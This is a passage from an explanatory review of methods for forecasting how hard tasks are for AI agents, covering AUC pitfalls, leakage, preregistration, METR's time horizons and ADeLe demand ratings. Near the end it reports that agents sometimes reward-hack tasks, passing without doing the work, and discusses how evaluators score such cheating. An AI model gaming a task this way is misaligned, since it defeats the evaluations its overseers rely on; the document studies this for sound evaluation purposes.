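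| Root-mean-square error | How far is a predicted quantity, such as a benchmark score, from the true one? | 0 |

Spearman's rank correlation compares positions in two orderings. With no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of tasks. If a forecaster ranks four tasks correctly except for swapping the two easiest, the squared differences add up to 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

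To calculate calibration error, a researcher groups forecasts with similar probabilities, finds the gap between each group's average forecast and its observed success rate, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the average of (predicted probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

In an invented example, three forecasters make predictions before an agent attempts 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. The agent solves 65 of the easy tasks and 25 of the hard ones.

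| Forecast for easy and hard tasks | AUC | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 30% | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.220 |
| 40% and 15% | 0.70 | 0.175 | 0.244 |
| 45% and 45% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.248 |

AUC doesn't distinguish the top two forecasters, because halving every probability leaves the order unchanged. Calibration error favours the forecaster who gave every task the same 45 percent, which matches the agent's overall success rate but doesn't help tell easy tasks from hard ones. The Brier score is sensitive to both problems and ranks the forecasters sensibly, but it also depends on how predictable the results are. If every task were a coin toss, even a perfectly informed forecaster could expect a score no better than 0.25.

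Root-mean-square error measures how far forecasts of quantities are from the actual values. A researcher squares the errors, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large errors count for more. Errors of 5, 5, 5 and 15 percentage points give 8.7, compared with a plain average of 7.5.

### How AUC can flatter a measure

AUC is the usual score for predictions of single results, and it can be high even if the difficulty measure is worthless. Krsteski and Meyer show why with the Rasch formula, in which the predicted chance of success rises with ability minus predicted difficulty. Take a success by agent *a* on task *t*, and a failure by agent *b* on task *u*. The prediction ranks this pair correctly if

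ability of *a* − predicted difficulty of *t* > ability of *b* − predicted difficulty of *u*

If every task gets the same predicted difficulty, the difficulties cancel:

AUC = P(ability of *a* > ability of *b*)

This is the chance that the successful agent is the more capable one. It is usually above one half because more capable agents succeed more often.

Suppose three agents attempt ten tasks each and solve 2, 5 and 8 of them. Together they have 15 successes and 15 failures, which can be paired in 15 × 15 = 225 ways. The successful agent is the abler one in 144 pairs and the weaker one in 24. In the remaining 57, the success and the failure belong to the same agent, and these ties count as half. A forecast that uses only the agents' abilities, with no information about the tasks, therefore has an AUC of (144 + 28.5) / 225, or about 0.77. If all three agents had solved half the tasks, the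 AUC would have been 0.5. A researcher can therefore raise the AUC of a useless difficulty measure by including some very weak and some very strong agents.

Krsteski and Meyer measured the effect in their data from 17 agent benchmarks.

| Difficulty assigned to each task | AUC |
|---|---|
| The difficulty fitted to the agents' results | 0.937 |
| The average difficulty of its benchmark | 0.806 |
| The same constant for every task | 0.715 |
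| The fitted difficulties, shuffled among the tasks | 0.610 |

Even predictions using shuffled difficulties beat chance, because the agents' abilities still carry some information. The 0.806 for benchmark averages may be the most misleading figure, because a predictor could reach it by identifying each task's benchmark, without distinguishing between tasks within it.

Krsteski and Meyer therefore call AUC unreliable for judging difficulty estimates and prefer to compare rankings of tasks within each benchmark. This is a good objection to quoting an AUC by itself, but it weakens the results of Ge and colleagues less. Their baseline, an agent's average success rate, also treats all tasks as equally hard, so the formula's lead of 0.123 on SWE-bench Verified must come from information about the tasks.

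AUC can also overstate a predictor's skill when the aim is to predict which run of a task will fail. Some developers want a monitor that stops an agent partway through a run that is going badly. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that solves one Django task in nine of ten runs and another in one of ten. A predictor that scores each run only by its task's failure rate has an AUC of 0.90 across all 20 runs, but exactly 0.5 within either task, because every run of a task gets the same score.

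In the larger datasets studied, more than 99.93 percent of the pairs used to compute an overall AUC compared runs from different tasks or different agents. Monitors using the early part of a run had an AUC of only 0.50 to 0.55 on repeated runs of the same task by the same agent. Stopping runs early would become worthwhile at an estimated AUC of roughly 0.84 to 0.93.

The problem also appears in question answering. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports that one measure of a model's certainty has an AUC of 0.799 overall but only 0.583 when comparing answers to the same question. Many benchmarks can't reveal this difference. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) points out that if a model attempts each problem only once, the data contain no two attempts at the same problem to compare.

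### Leakage

Leakage occurs when a predictor gets information it would not have in real use, such as information about the hidden results. It is common. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) found 20 papers, from 17 fields, that document errors in their field's use of machine learning. The errors affected 329 studies, and all 20 papers described leakage.

The simplest problem is that test data can appear in the training data. In AI forecasting, an AI system may have trained on a benchmark's tasks, and so may a language model that helps to rate their difficulty. Krsteski and Meyer give a possible example of the first. An OpenAI audit had discussed one Django task as an example of contamination, and agents solved it in 72 percent of attempts, more often than its description suggested. This is weak evidence, because it is only one task and the gap was modest. A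 language model that rates tasks could have an additional advantage if its training data included public discussions of which tasks agents fail.

Some features are legitimate in one forecast but leak information in another. The formula that Ge and colleagues tested uses each task's reference solution and tests as well as the problem report. Someone designing a benchmark usually has the solution and tests, but someone forecasting when AI will fix a bug that nobody has fixed does not. On SWE-bench Verified, ratings based on all three scored 0.845, and ratings based on the problem report alone scored 0.786. On GSO, a set of code optimisation tasks, the score fell from 0.774 to 0.710, which is no better than the baseline's 0.718. The higher GSO score is therefore no evidence that the method could predict the difficulty of unsolved optimisation problems.

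Researchers can also leak information from the test set through their own choices. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard protection, in which researchers fit candidate predictors on a training set, choose between them on a validation set, and use the test set once. If they adjust the predictor after a disappointing test score and test it again on the same set, the new score is no longer an unbiased estimate of how it will do on fresh data.

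Ge and colleagues let held-out tasks influence their choice of features. They tried 17 language models as the source of one group of features and kept the one that did best on held-out tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They also chose their 15 task ratings by hand, using a different random split from the final one to limit the bias. But both splits drew on the same tasks, so tasks in the final test had already influenced the choice of ratings. The effect on the results is probably small, at least for the choice of model, because the 17 scores ranged only from 0.791 to 0.824 and even the lowest was well above the baseline.

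A held-out test can mislead even when each result is kept out of its own prediction. Suppose an agent solves a task in six of ten runs, and a researcher predicts each run from the success rate of the other nine. The other nine include five successes if the run succeeded, which gives a prediction of 56 percent, and six if it failed, which gives 67 percent. Every failed run therefore gets a higher predicted chance of success than every successful run. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* shows that the AUC within a task is always exactly 0 under this procedure.

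Flawed tasks distort a test even when nothing has leaked. The OpenAI audit covered 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4 percent). If a test rejects correct repairs, agents will fail an easy task. A measure that correctly rates the task as easy will then score worse than one that predicts failure by picking up signs of a bad test rather than difficulty.

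### Preregistration and multiple comparisons

Even without leakage, a researcher can try several versions of a prediction question and publish only the one with the most impressive result. Hofman and colleagues describe a study that tried to predict how often people would re-post a social media message. Predicting whether a message would get at least ten re-posts gave an accuracy close to 100 percent, but few messages reach ten re-posts, so always predicting "no" would have been nearly as accurate. Predictions of the number of re-posts explained only about 35 percent of the variation.

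Preregistration makes this harder to hide, because readers can compare the published paper with a dated plan that the researchers filed before the analysis. Hofman and colleagues propose two stages. Researchers would record the question, outcome, features, split, scores and baselines before training any model. They would register again after choosing a final model and before opening the test set.

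A preregistered test can fail unambiguously. *Before the Choice* (2026) describes a probe that used a language model's internal activations to pick the right one of six candidates in each case. The cases came in 293 pairs, and the probe had to be right on both cases in a pair. The plan required it to beat four comparisons at once. The probe got 2.0 percent of the pairs right, compared with about 2.8 percent expected from guessing, and scored 17.4 percentage points below a baseline that used text and an observed choice. The paper reports that the hypothesis was not met.

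A preregistered test can still be badly designed. Researchers can preregister a random split when the question is about future models, or a feature that leaks the answer. Preregistration also offers weak protection if the results are already public, as they are for most popular benchmarks, because the researchers may already know roughly what they will find. Hofman and colleagues acknowledge that preregistration discourages choices based on the data but does not necessarily eliminate them.

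Preregistration also doesn't remove the problem of testing many things. A researcher who tests 40 features unrelated to difficulty, as in the earlier example, can still expect about two to fit by luck, even after registering all 40 in advance. *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026), a study of word reference in small language models, preregistered four hypotheses and did not correct for multiple tests, on the grounds that each tested a distinct prediction. This is reasonable if readers judge each claim separately, but not if success on any one of them would count as support for the same broad theory. The plan in *Before the Choice* needed no correction because the probe had to pass all four comparisons, not just one.

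The Holm–Bonferroni method is a common correction for multiple comparisons. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if there were no real effect. A researcher with six comparisons multiplies the smallest p-value by six, the next by five, and so on, and stops at the first product above 0.05. Ge and colleagues made six comparisons in their test on hidden benchmarks. The three largest p-values were 0.0026, 0.0070 and 0.0280, which became 0.0078, 0.0140 and 0.0280 after correction, so all six stayed below 0.05.

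Correcting for multiple comparisons can narrow an apparently broad finding. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) examined whether probes that recover a sentence's grammatical structure from a model's activations do better on sentences where the model gets the grammar right. After a Holm–Bonferroni correction, only 8 of 67 sets of test sentences showed this pattern for at least five models.

The correction covers only the comparisons that researchers count. In their test on hidden tasks, Ge and colleagues corrected for 12 comparisons, which did not include the 17 language models they tried as feature sources. The correction also does not help if the p-values themselves are too small. Ge and colleagues calculated the p-values for that test by resampling the scores from 20 random splits of the same tasks, which gave a 95 percent interval of 0.122 to 0.124 for the combined formula's lead on SWE-bench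 Verified. The interval is narrow because it reflects only how the lead varies between splits. A forecaster needs to know how much the lead would vary with a different set of tasks. For the hidden benchmarks, Ge and colleagues resampled tasks instead, and the interval for the best formula's lead on GSO ran from 0.040 to 0.166.

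## Human completion time as a measure of task difficulty

METR's time horizons have made human completion time the best-known measure of how hard a task is for an AI agent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the method. Like the Rasch model, it predicts success from the gap between an agent's ability and a task's difficulty, but it defines difficulty as the logarithm of the time a skilled person needs instead of fitting it to AI systems' results.

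### From timed tasks to a horizon

The method has five steps:

1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. The original suite had 170, which took people between one second and 30 hours. The shortest 66 are single decisions, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Most of the others come from HCAST, METR's set of software tasks, and seven are machine learning research problems rated at eight hours each.
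2. Time skilled people on them. METR's testers had about five years of relevant experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.
3. Run each agent about eight times on every task and mark each run as a success or a failure.
4. Fit a curve for each agent that relates its chance of success to the logarithm of human time.
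5. Find the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, which is the agent's 50% time horizon. The length at which it crosses 80 percent is the 80% horizon.

The curve in step 4 is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is the task's human time, h is the agent's 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The fit finds h and β. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks, because an agent tends to succeed or fail on all of them together.

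Suppose the fit gives an agent a 50% horizon of 64 minutes and a β of 0.6. A 16-minute task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so the exponent is −1.2 and the chance of success is 77 percent. A 256-minute task is two doublings longer, and the chance is 23 percent. An 80 percent chance of success means odds of 4 to 1. Dividing the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.386, by β gives 2.31 doublings, so the 80% horizon is 64 / 2^2.31, or about 13 minutes. This is about five times shorter than the 50% horizon, consistent with the four- to sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues found.

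### How closely time tracks success

Kwa and colleagues found that the average success rate of the models they tested fell steadily with the logarithm of the time humans took to complete a task (R² = 0.83). METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a summary of the same work, reports that the models of early 2025 succeeded almost 100 percent of the time on tasks that took humans under four minutes, and less than 10 percent of the time on tasks that took them over about four hours.

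Much of that fit comes from the wide range of task lengths. Almost any sensible measure would separate a three-second question from an eight-hour research problem, but a forecaster is more likely to need help telling a twenty-minute task from a two-hour one. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used a flexible curve instead of a straight line to relate log time to difficulty in METR's later data, which cover 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A system whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both gains are tenfold.

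The flexible curve also predicted better than the straight line on task families left out of the fit. It did so on all 12 scores that Nguyen and Fithian calculated, although the results for most individual systems were too noisy to show which of the two was better.

One possible reason for the flat stretch is how people spend their time on short tasks. METR staff watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A 15-minute task may therefore differ from a 5-minute one mostly in how long these steps take.

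This problem affects the ranking of systems less than it affects their horizons in minutes. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each system's ability without converting it to time, rescaled the abilities, and got numbers almost identical to METR's horizons (an R² of 0.996). A horizon is a good summary of how a system did on METR's tasks, but whether it corresponds to a particular number of human minutes depends on the shape of the curve.

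In *BRIDGE*, Liu and colleagues fitted task difficulties to the results of AI models alone and then compared them with human times. On METR's tasks, difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81), and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time. They had a theoretical reason to expect a linear relationship. If ability and the logarithm of the time horizon both rise steadily with calendar time, they rise in proportion to each other. But this argument concerns the best systems over the years, so individual tasks could still lie far from the line.

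The relationship was weaker on other benchmarks. The line fitted on METR's tasks predicted human solving times for Cybench's computer security challenges with an R² of 0.45, though 92.3 percent of the predictions were within a factor of two. Krsteski and Meyer repeated the exercise with 1,676 tasks from their collection of agent benchmarks. The rank correlation between predicted and actual human time was 0.42 on hidden tasks and averaged 0.46 on hidden benchmarks, though it varied widely between benchmarks. An R² of 0.81 is equivalent to a correlation of 0.9, so this is a large drop. A narrower range of task lengths within most benchmarks and rougher estimates of human time could explain some of it.

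### Whose time, and at what kind of work

Human completion time also depends on who does the task. Kwa and colleagues had maintainers and outside contractors work on five real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One issue required adding simple comments to ten Python files. Maintainers finished it in under five minutes, a contractor took 93 minutes, and the AI agents failed in all 30 runs.

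The agents' results on these issues were roughly what the contractors' times would predict, and much worse than the maintainers' times would. For a forecaster this difference can reverse the answer. Another issue took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113. The invented agent with a 64-minute horizon would have a 73 percent chance of success by the first figure and 38 percent by the second. (The three real agents scored zero on it.)

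Kwa and colleagues suggest that time horizons correspond better to the work of a person without much context, but a handful of issues is weak evidence, and the contractors and agents struggled for different reasons. The contractors often didn't know the tools the code used, while the agents knew the tools but had trouble with the larger codebase.

The same problem appeared on SWE-bench Verified, where annotators had estimated how long each task would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting familiar with the code. METR's contractors tried four tasks labelled as taking under 15 minutes, and needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two tasks labelled as one to four hours took two to three hours, within the labelled range. Because the labels were too low mainly for easy tasks, they made weak models look weaker. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks and 0.8 minutes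 on SWE-bench Verified, while the stronger o1 had horizons of 39 minutes on METR's tasks and 51 minutes on SWE-bench Verified. The labels therefore exaggerated the rate of progress from one model to the next.

Outside software, human completion time can lose most of its predictive power. In METR's test on questions about videos, length barely predicted success. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found another case in a much larger sample. Experienced workers judged language models' answers to thousands of representative labour-market tasks, and the success rate fell only slowly as the tasks got longer. The difference from METR's results may be partly because the workers judged written responses rather than an agent's work in a live environment.

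A shallow curve also makes the horizon unstable, so a large jump in horizon could reflect a modest change in what the model can do. Suppose a new model's odds of success on every task are 1.65 times its predecessor's. Under the formula above, the horizon grows by a factor of 1.8 if β is 0.6. If β is 0.095, so that each doubling of task length raises the odds of failure by only a tenth, the horizon grows by a factor of 38.

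### Looking for what time leaves out

Human time would be sufficient if no other feature of a task improved the forecast. Kwa and colleagues looked for such features by scoring the HCAST and research tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, which they expected to make real work harder than benchmark tasks. The factors include a limited resource that the agent can waste, an environment that changes by itself, and no way to check an answer before submitting it. A task gets one point for each factor present.

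Among tasks that took humans the same time, agents did worse on the messier ones. Each extra point on the messiness score lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to what human time predicted, and messiness explained a quarter of the remaining variation. Human time alone was therefore not a sufficient measure of difficulty, at least for the models of early 2025. Progress was similar on messier and cleaner tasks, however. On tasks under an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and the cleaner half.

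METR's tasks provide little evidence about very messy work, because their messiness scores averaged 3.2 out of 16 and none exceeded 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15 on the same scale. Kwa and colleagues also warn that they chose factors that seemed to be difficult for current models, so the adjustment might work less well for models released much earlier or later.

A change that makes a task harder for people can make it easier for an agent. METR modified a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of documents, giving the files meaningless names and telling the solver less about where to look. Human completion time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate rose from 34 to 50 percent. The original instructions mentioned the "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact phrase, failed to find it because the document used a slightly different name,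 and then guessed. Without the hint, o1 searched more broadly.

An analysis published in 2026 tested a wider set of features on newer models. The analyst had GPT-5.4 explore each HCAST and research task with the tools an agent would have, and mark about 25 features as present or absent. The features included whether an agent could check its score with little effort, whether known approaches were enough, and whether a team could split up the work. For each task, the analyst then took the difference between the actual success rate and the rate predicted from human time, and averaged it over two OpenAI models (GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6). If human time is enough to predict success, none of the features should be related to this difference.

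Almost none of the features were predictive. Before the full analysis, the analyst had named three as the most promising, including one for tasks where progress is easy to measure and no new ideas are needed. All three had small effects, and one effect was in the opposite direction from the one expected. In a longer preregistered list, the only feature with a significant effect in the expected direction was whether an agent could solve the task by combining known approaches. That effect was barely significant, and on only one of the three statistics used.

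The analyst does not conclude that human time is enough, and gives several reasons:

- The confidence intervals were wide, so they leave room for effects that would matter to a forecaster.
- METR's tasks are nearly all automatically graded software problems, which limits how much the features can vary.
- GPT-5.4 had no reference solutions to look at, and the analyst checked only some of its ratings.
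- A yes-or-no rating discards information. A task may need a little originality or a great deal.
- Noise in the human times and in the agents' scores could hide a real relationship.

The analyst still suspects that agents do best on tasks that resemble their training data and on tasks where they can improve a solution bit by bit.

Other evidence also makes the null result look more like a failure to find the missing features than evidence that none exist. If human time captured everything about difficulty, the models' residuals would be uncorrelated, but Kwa and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.38 between models. Some tasks were harder than their length suggested for many models at once. Nguyen and Fithian looked at sets of repeated runs of the same system on the same task. If the chance of success depended only on the system and the task's length, about 60 percent of these sets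 should have been all successes or all failures, but 83 percent were. Something besides length often determines whether a system can do a task, though it may be specific to one system and one task rather than a general feature.

### Why longer tasks should be harder

METR's explanation is that agents usually have the skills for each step but struggle to string many steps together. If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of completing the task is pⁿ. If p is 0.99, an agent has an 80 percent chance of completing 22 steps and a 50 percent chance of completing 69.

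The philosopher Toby Ord turned this idea into a half-life model in 2025. An agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Its success rate then halves each time the task grows by one horizon:

P(success) = 2^(−t / h)

The model has no β, so a single number determines the whole curve. Here are its predictions for an agent with a 64-minute horizon, alongside those from METR's formula with a β of 0.6.

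| | METR's formula | Half-life model |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a 16-minute task | 77% | 84% |
| Success on a 64-minute task | 50% | 50% |
| Success on a 256-minute task | 23% | 6% |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 21 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 19 seconds | 56 seconds |

Under the half-life model, the 80% horizon is always 3.1 times shorter than the 50% horizon. In METR's data it is four to six times shorter, so success rates fall more gradually with task length than a constant failure rate implies.

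A mixture of tasks could produce this gentler fall even if the half-life model were exactly right for each kind of task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on half of its tasks and 200 minutes on the other half. Across all the tasks, its 50% horizon is 52 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 13, a ratio of 4.1. If so, the mismatch would be another sign that human time leaves out something important about the tasks.

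A different explanation is that the risk changes as a task goes on. Ududec (2025), in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk by a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, starts from the same product of step probabilities but lets them vary. The surprisal of a step is the negative logarithm of its chance of going well, so a risky step has a high surprisal. The chance of completing the whole task is then

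P(success) = exp(−total surprisal)

Ududec assumes that the total grows roughly as a power of task length, t^α, multiplied by terms for the model and the task. An α of 1 gives the half-life model. A smaller α means each step adds less risk than the one before, perhaps because an agent that has understood the problem is less likely to go wrong later. The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 3.1^(1/α), so METR's ratios of four to six would require an α of about 0.8 to 0.6.

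The talk was partly an attempt to explain why METR's 50% and 80% horizons had grown at almost the same pace, although 80% reliability might seem much harder to improve. Any of these models predicts equal growth if the curve has the same shape for every agent, so the parallel trends don't favor one model over another. Researchers can distinguish the models by the size of the gap between the two horizons and by success on tasks several times longer than the horizon.

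Ududec also tested the new formula on the errors left by METR's fit, in which certain groups of models tended to be wrong about the same tasks. That pattern disappeared with the new formula, but a similar pattern among groups of tasks remained, and Ududec did not know why.

All of these theories treat human time as a count of steps, which is doubtful for short tasks. Under the half-life model, an agent that succeeds on 95 percent of 2-minute tasks should succeed on only 46 percent of 30-minute tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly changed over this range. The simplest version also assumes that one bad step makes the whole run fail. In a sample of failed runs, 12 of 31 by an early GPT-4 model failed because the agent repeated an action that had already failed, compared with 2 of 32 by o1. Newer agents recover from more of their mistakes, so for them a "step" has to mean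 a stretch of work that includes the chance to correct errors.

### Can all difficulty be measured in hours?

*The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a 2025 essay, objects to measuring tasks on a scale of time. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory, and Roald Amundsen took about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but the essay questions whether Amundsen's achievement was three fifths as hard in any meaningful sense. Digging a canal by hand is physically hard, ending a war is hard because of the people involved, and discovering a law of nature is hard in yet another way. Longer tasks may be harder if other things are equal, which they rarely are. The essay also points out that nobody would describe Isaac Newton's unusual productivity by saying that he had a long time horizon.

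One commenter replied that a useful measure for AI systems need not describe differences between people. Working memory matters a lot to human reasoning, but it might explain little about minds with vastly more of it. This answers the point about Newton, but not those about Shannon and Amundsen.

Another reply was that the horizon is an empirical regularity and doesn't need a theory. Researchers had no first-principles reason to expect a language model's error at predicting text to track its performance on so many other tasks, but they use that relationship anyway. Critics in the same discussion answered that METR's checks all involved verifiable software work, so the checks provide little evidence about other kinds of difficulty. The critics counted METR's later work on other domains as weak evidence for horizons.

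The results on labour market tasks and videos suggest that the objection is right about comparisons across domains, since tasks that take people an hour have different success rates in different kinds of work. Kwa and colleagues accept much of this, saying that a horizon is always relative to a domain, a set of tasks and the skill of the people timed. The objection has less force within software engineering, where time predicts average success over a wide range.

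The objection is even stronger for research. METR's method requires several people to do the same task, but contractors can't be timed on discovering information theory because they already know it. The essay also argues that problems with a known test for success tend to be easier, and that developers can train models on them. If so, a horizon measured on these problems would overstate what an agent can do on open problems that take people just as long.

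### Long tasks, missing times and cheating

The measurement is weakest for long tasks, where forecasters now need it most. In January, METR (2026) released a second version of the suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger suite as nearly saturated. When an agent solves almost every task, the data no longer show where its success rate drops to one half, and the horizon depends on how the fitted curve continues beyond the longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the same relationship between completion time and success rate is not guaranteed to hold there. The curve could have another flat stretch, or a steep one, among tasks that take people weeks.

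A growing share of tasks also lacks a measured human time. In the original study, researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks, about 12 percent of the total, because no usable human attempt existed. In the later data, 29 percent of the 228 tasks had no valid measured time.

Even a measured time can be misleading. On the HCAST and research tasks, only 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded, and METR calculates HCAST task lengths from successes alone. Fast workers are more likely to finish, so the recorded times for long tasks are probably too short, which would make agents look less capable than they are. Some attempts failed because METR's payment scheme gave testers a reason to abandon a hard task and start another. Applying the method to the testers gives a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them for up to eight hours on a task and would have expected a horizon of about eight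 hours. Kwa and colleagues consider the 1.5-hour figure artificially low, so a two-hour horizon would not show that an agent had overtaken skilled engineers.

Evaluators must also decide how to score runs in which an agent cheats, and no option is clearly right. Some tasks in the first suite were easy to "reward-hack", meaning an agent could pass without doing the work, and METR changed or removed tasks with such flaws for version 1.1. When an agent cheats, METR scores the run as zero, though the agent might have been able to solve the task honestly. Suppose an agent honestly solves 50 percent of one-hour tasks, cheats on 23 percent and fails the rest. With a β of 0.6, its horizon is one hour if cheating counts as failure, about two hours if the evaluator leaves those runs out, and just over three hours if they count as successes.

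## Predicting difficulty before a system attempts the task

Human completion times are expensive to collect and often missing. A cheaper option is to estimate difficulty from the task's materials, before any person or machine attempts it. Zhou and colleagues have a language model rate the abilities that a task demands. Ge and colleagues fit a formula to features of coding tasks, such as the problem report and the tests. Krsteski and Meyer measure how uncertain a small language model is as it reads a larger model's reasoning about the task. All three methods rely on past results to turn these inputs into a forecast, so their usefulness depends on how well the forecasts carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

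### Rating what a task demands

Zhou and colleagues released their method, ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), as a preprint in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in April 2026. Of its 18 rubrics, 11 describe general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five describe areas of knowledge. The other two, atypicality (how unlike familiar material a question is) and volume (how much work it contains), describe what makes a question harder without requiring more ability. For example, ten easy additions marked as a single question have more volume than one addition, but the arithmetic is no harder. A nineteenth number, from 0 to 100, measures how hard the answer is to guess, so multiple-choice questions score lower than open ones.

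GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, uses a rubric to assign each question a level from 0 to 5 or above. Three example questions illustrate each level. To make the scales comparable, Zhou and colleagues tie the levels to how rare the skill is among people. A random sample of 1,000 people should nearly always include someone who can answer a level 3 question, while level 4 would require a sample of 10,000. They took this rule of thumb from education statistics and leave proper calibration to future work.

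Five of the paper's authors checked GPT-4o's ratings on 50 questions per rubric, with three people rating each question. Agreement between GPT-4o's ratings and their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 usually counts as good. This is evidence that GPT-4o applies the rubrics as the authors intended. Testing whether the levels predict failure requires results from models.

### From ratings to an ability profile

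Zhou and colleagues got those results by running 15 language models on 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. The questions fall into 63 "tasks", meaning types of question. Accuracy ranged from 10 percent for the weakest model, Babbage-002, to 84 percent for the strongest, OpenAI's o1.

Estimating a model's ability on one scale starts with grouping the questions by their level on that scale, leaving out any that make a higher demand on another scale. A falling curve is then fitted to the success rates, and the area under it is the model's ability, which is roughly the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, has an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences and averaged 62 percent on the questions used for that estimate. Adding hundreds of copies of the level 5 questions would push the average below 40 percent, but the ability would stay at 4.3.

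A different set of questions could still change the estimate of a model's ability. Few questions demand only one ability, so if the hard science questions are also long, a model that struggles with long questions will look weak in science. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on how the demands are correlated in their questions.

A forecaster who has a profile for the model and ratings for the task can compare the two scale by scale. In the earlier example, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 faces a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. Subtracting the demands from the abilities gives gaps of +1, −2, +3 and +2. Zhou and colleagues predict failure because of the second gap. To get a probability, they apply the function from the Rasch formula to each gap, which gives 0.73, 0.12, 0.95 and 0.88. The forecast depends heavily on how one combines these four numbers.

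| Way of combining | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| Multiply them, as if each ability were a separate hurdle | 7% |
| Take the lowest | 12% |
| Take the geometric mean | 52% |
| Take the ordinary average | 67% |

Zhou and colleagues tested a family of averages on the real data, and the best one lay between the geometric mean and the ordinary average. In this example, it would give a 57 percent chance of success (leaving out a term for guessing), so it doesn't predict the failure that seems obvious from the profile. With 18 scales instead of four, a single shortfall would count for even less. The formula's AUC averaged 0.757 across the 15 models, and its predicted probabilities were off by about 11 percentage points on average.

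The *Nature* version illustrates the comparison with a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The model's abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning are 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2. A typical question from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, has demands of 2, 1 and 0 on those scales, and the model solved 90.5 percent of the set. OlymMATH Hard has demands of around 4 and sometimes 5, and the model solved 13.3 percent. The profile also helps explain why the model did slightly worse on the science questions of GPQA (59.1 percent) than on OlymMATH Easy (61.8 percent), although GPQA demands less reasoning. GPQA demands much more knowledge of science, which a single scale for reasoning would not measure.

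### How well the demand ratings predict success

The best-known ADeLe results come from a predictor that doesn't use the ability profile. For each of the 15 models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, on that model's own results. The forest takes a question's 19 ratings and outputs the probability that the model will answer correctly. They held out a tenth of the questions at a time, so each forest learned from about 14,500 graded answers. The method therefore forecasts how a known model will do on a new question, and a newly released model would have to answer thousands of questions first.

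They compared the forests with two other predictors that work directly from the question's text. One was another random forest, given the average of the question's word vectors (lists of numbers that represent word meanings). The other was a small Llama model fine-tuned to predict success from the question. Fine-tuning took about 300 hours on a graphics processor for each of the 15 models, while the demand-based forest took four seconds on a laptop chip once the ratings existed.

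On randomly hidden questions, the demand ratings had an average AUC of 0.84, as did the fine-tuned Llama, and the word vectors had about 0.81. When the researchers hid whole tasks, the scores fell to 0.81 for the ratings, 0.79 for Llama and 0.74 for the word vectors. With whole benchmarks hidden, the ratings scored 0.75, and Zhou and colleagues report that both rivals lost much more. The calibration error of the demand-based forests rose from 0.01 on random questions to 0.02 on new tasks and 0.04 on new benchmarks. (All of these averages give more weight to the stronger models.)

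Differences between benchmarks can inflate these AUCs, though differences in ability between systems can't, because each AUC concerns a single model. GPT-4o answered 27 percent of the questions correctly on ChemLLMBench and 99 percent on Date Arithmetic, so a predictor that only recognised the benchmark would do much better than chance. The fine-tuned Llama could easily have learned to do this, which would explain why it matched the demand ratings on random questions and fell behind on new ones. A forecast that used the model's average score on each benchmark would have been a harder baseline to beat than one that used only its overall average, which scores exactly 0.5.

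Zhou and colleagues also repeated the test with fewer ratings.

| Ratings used | Random questions | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most useful | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
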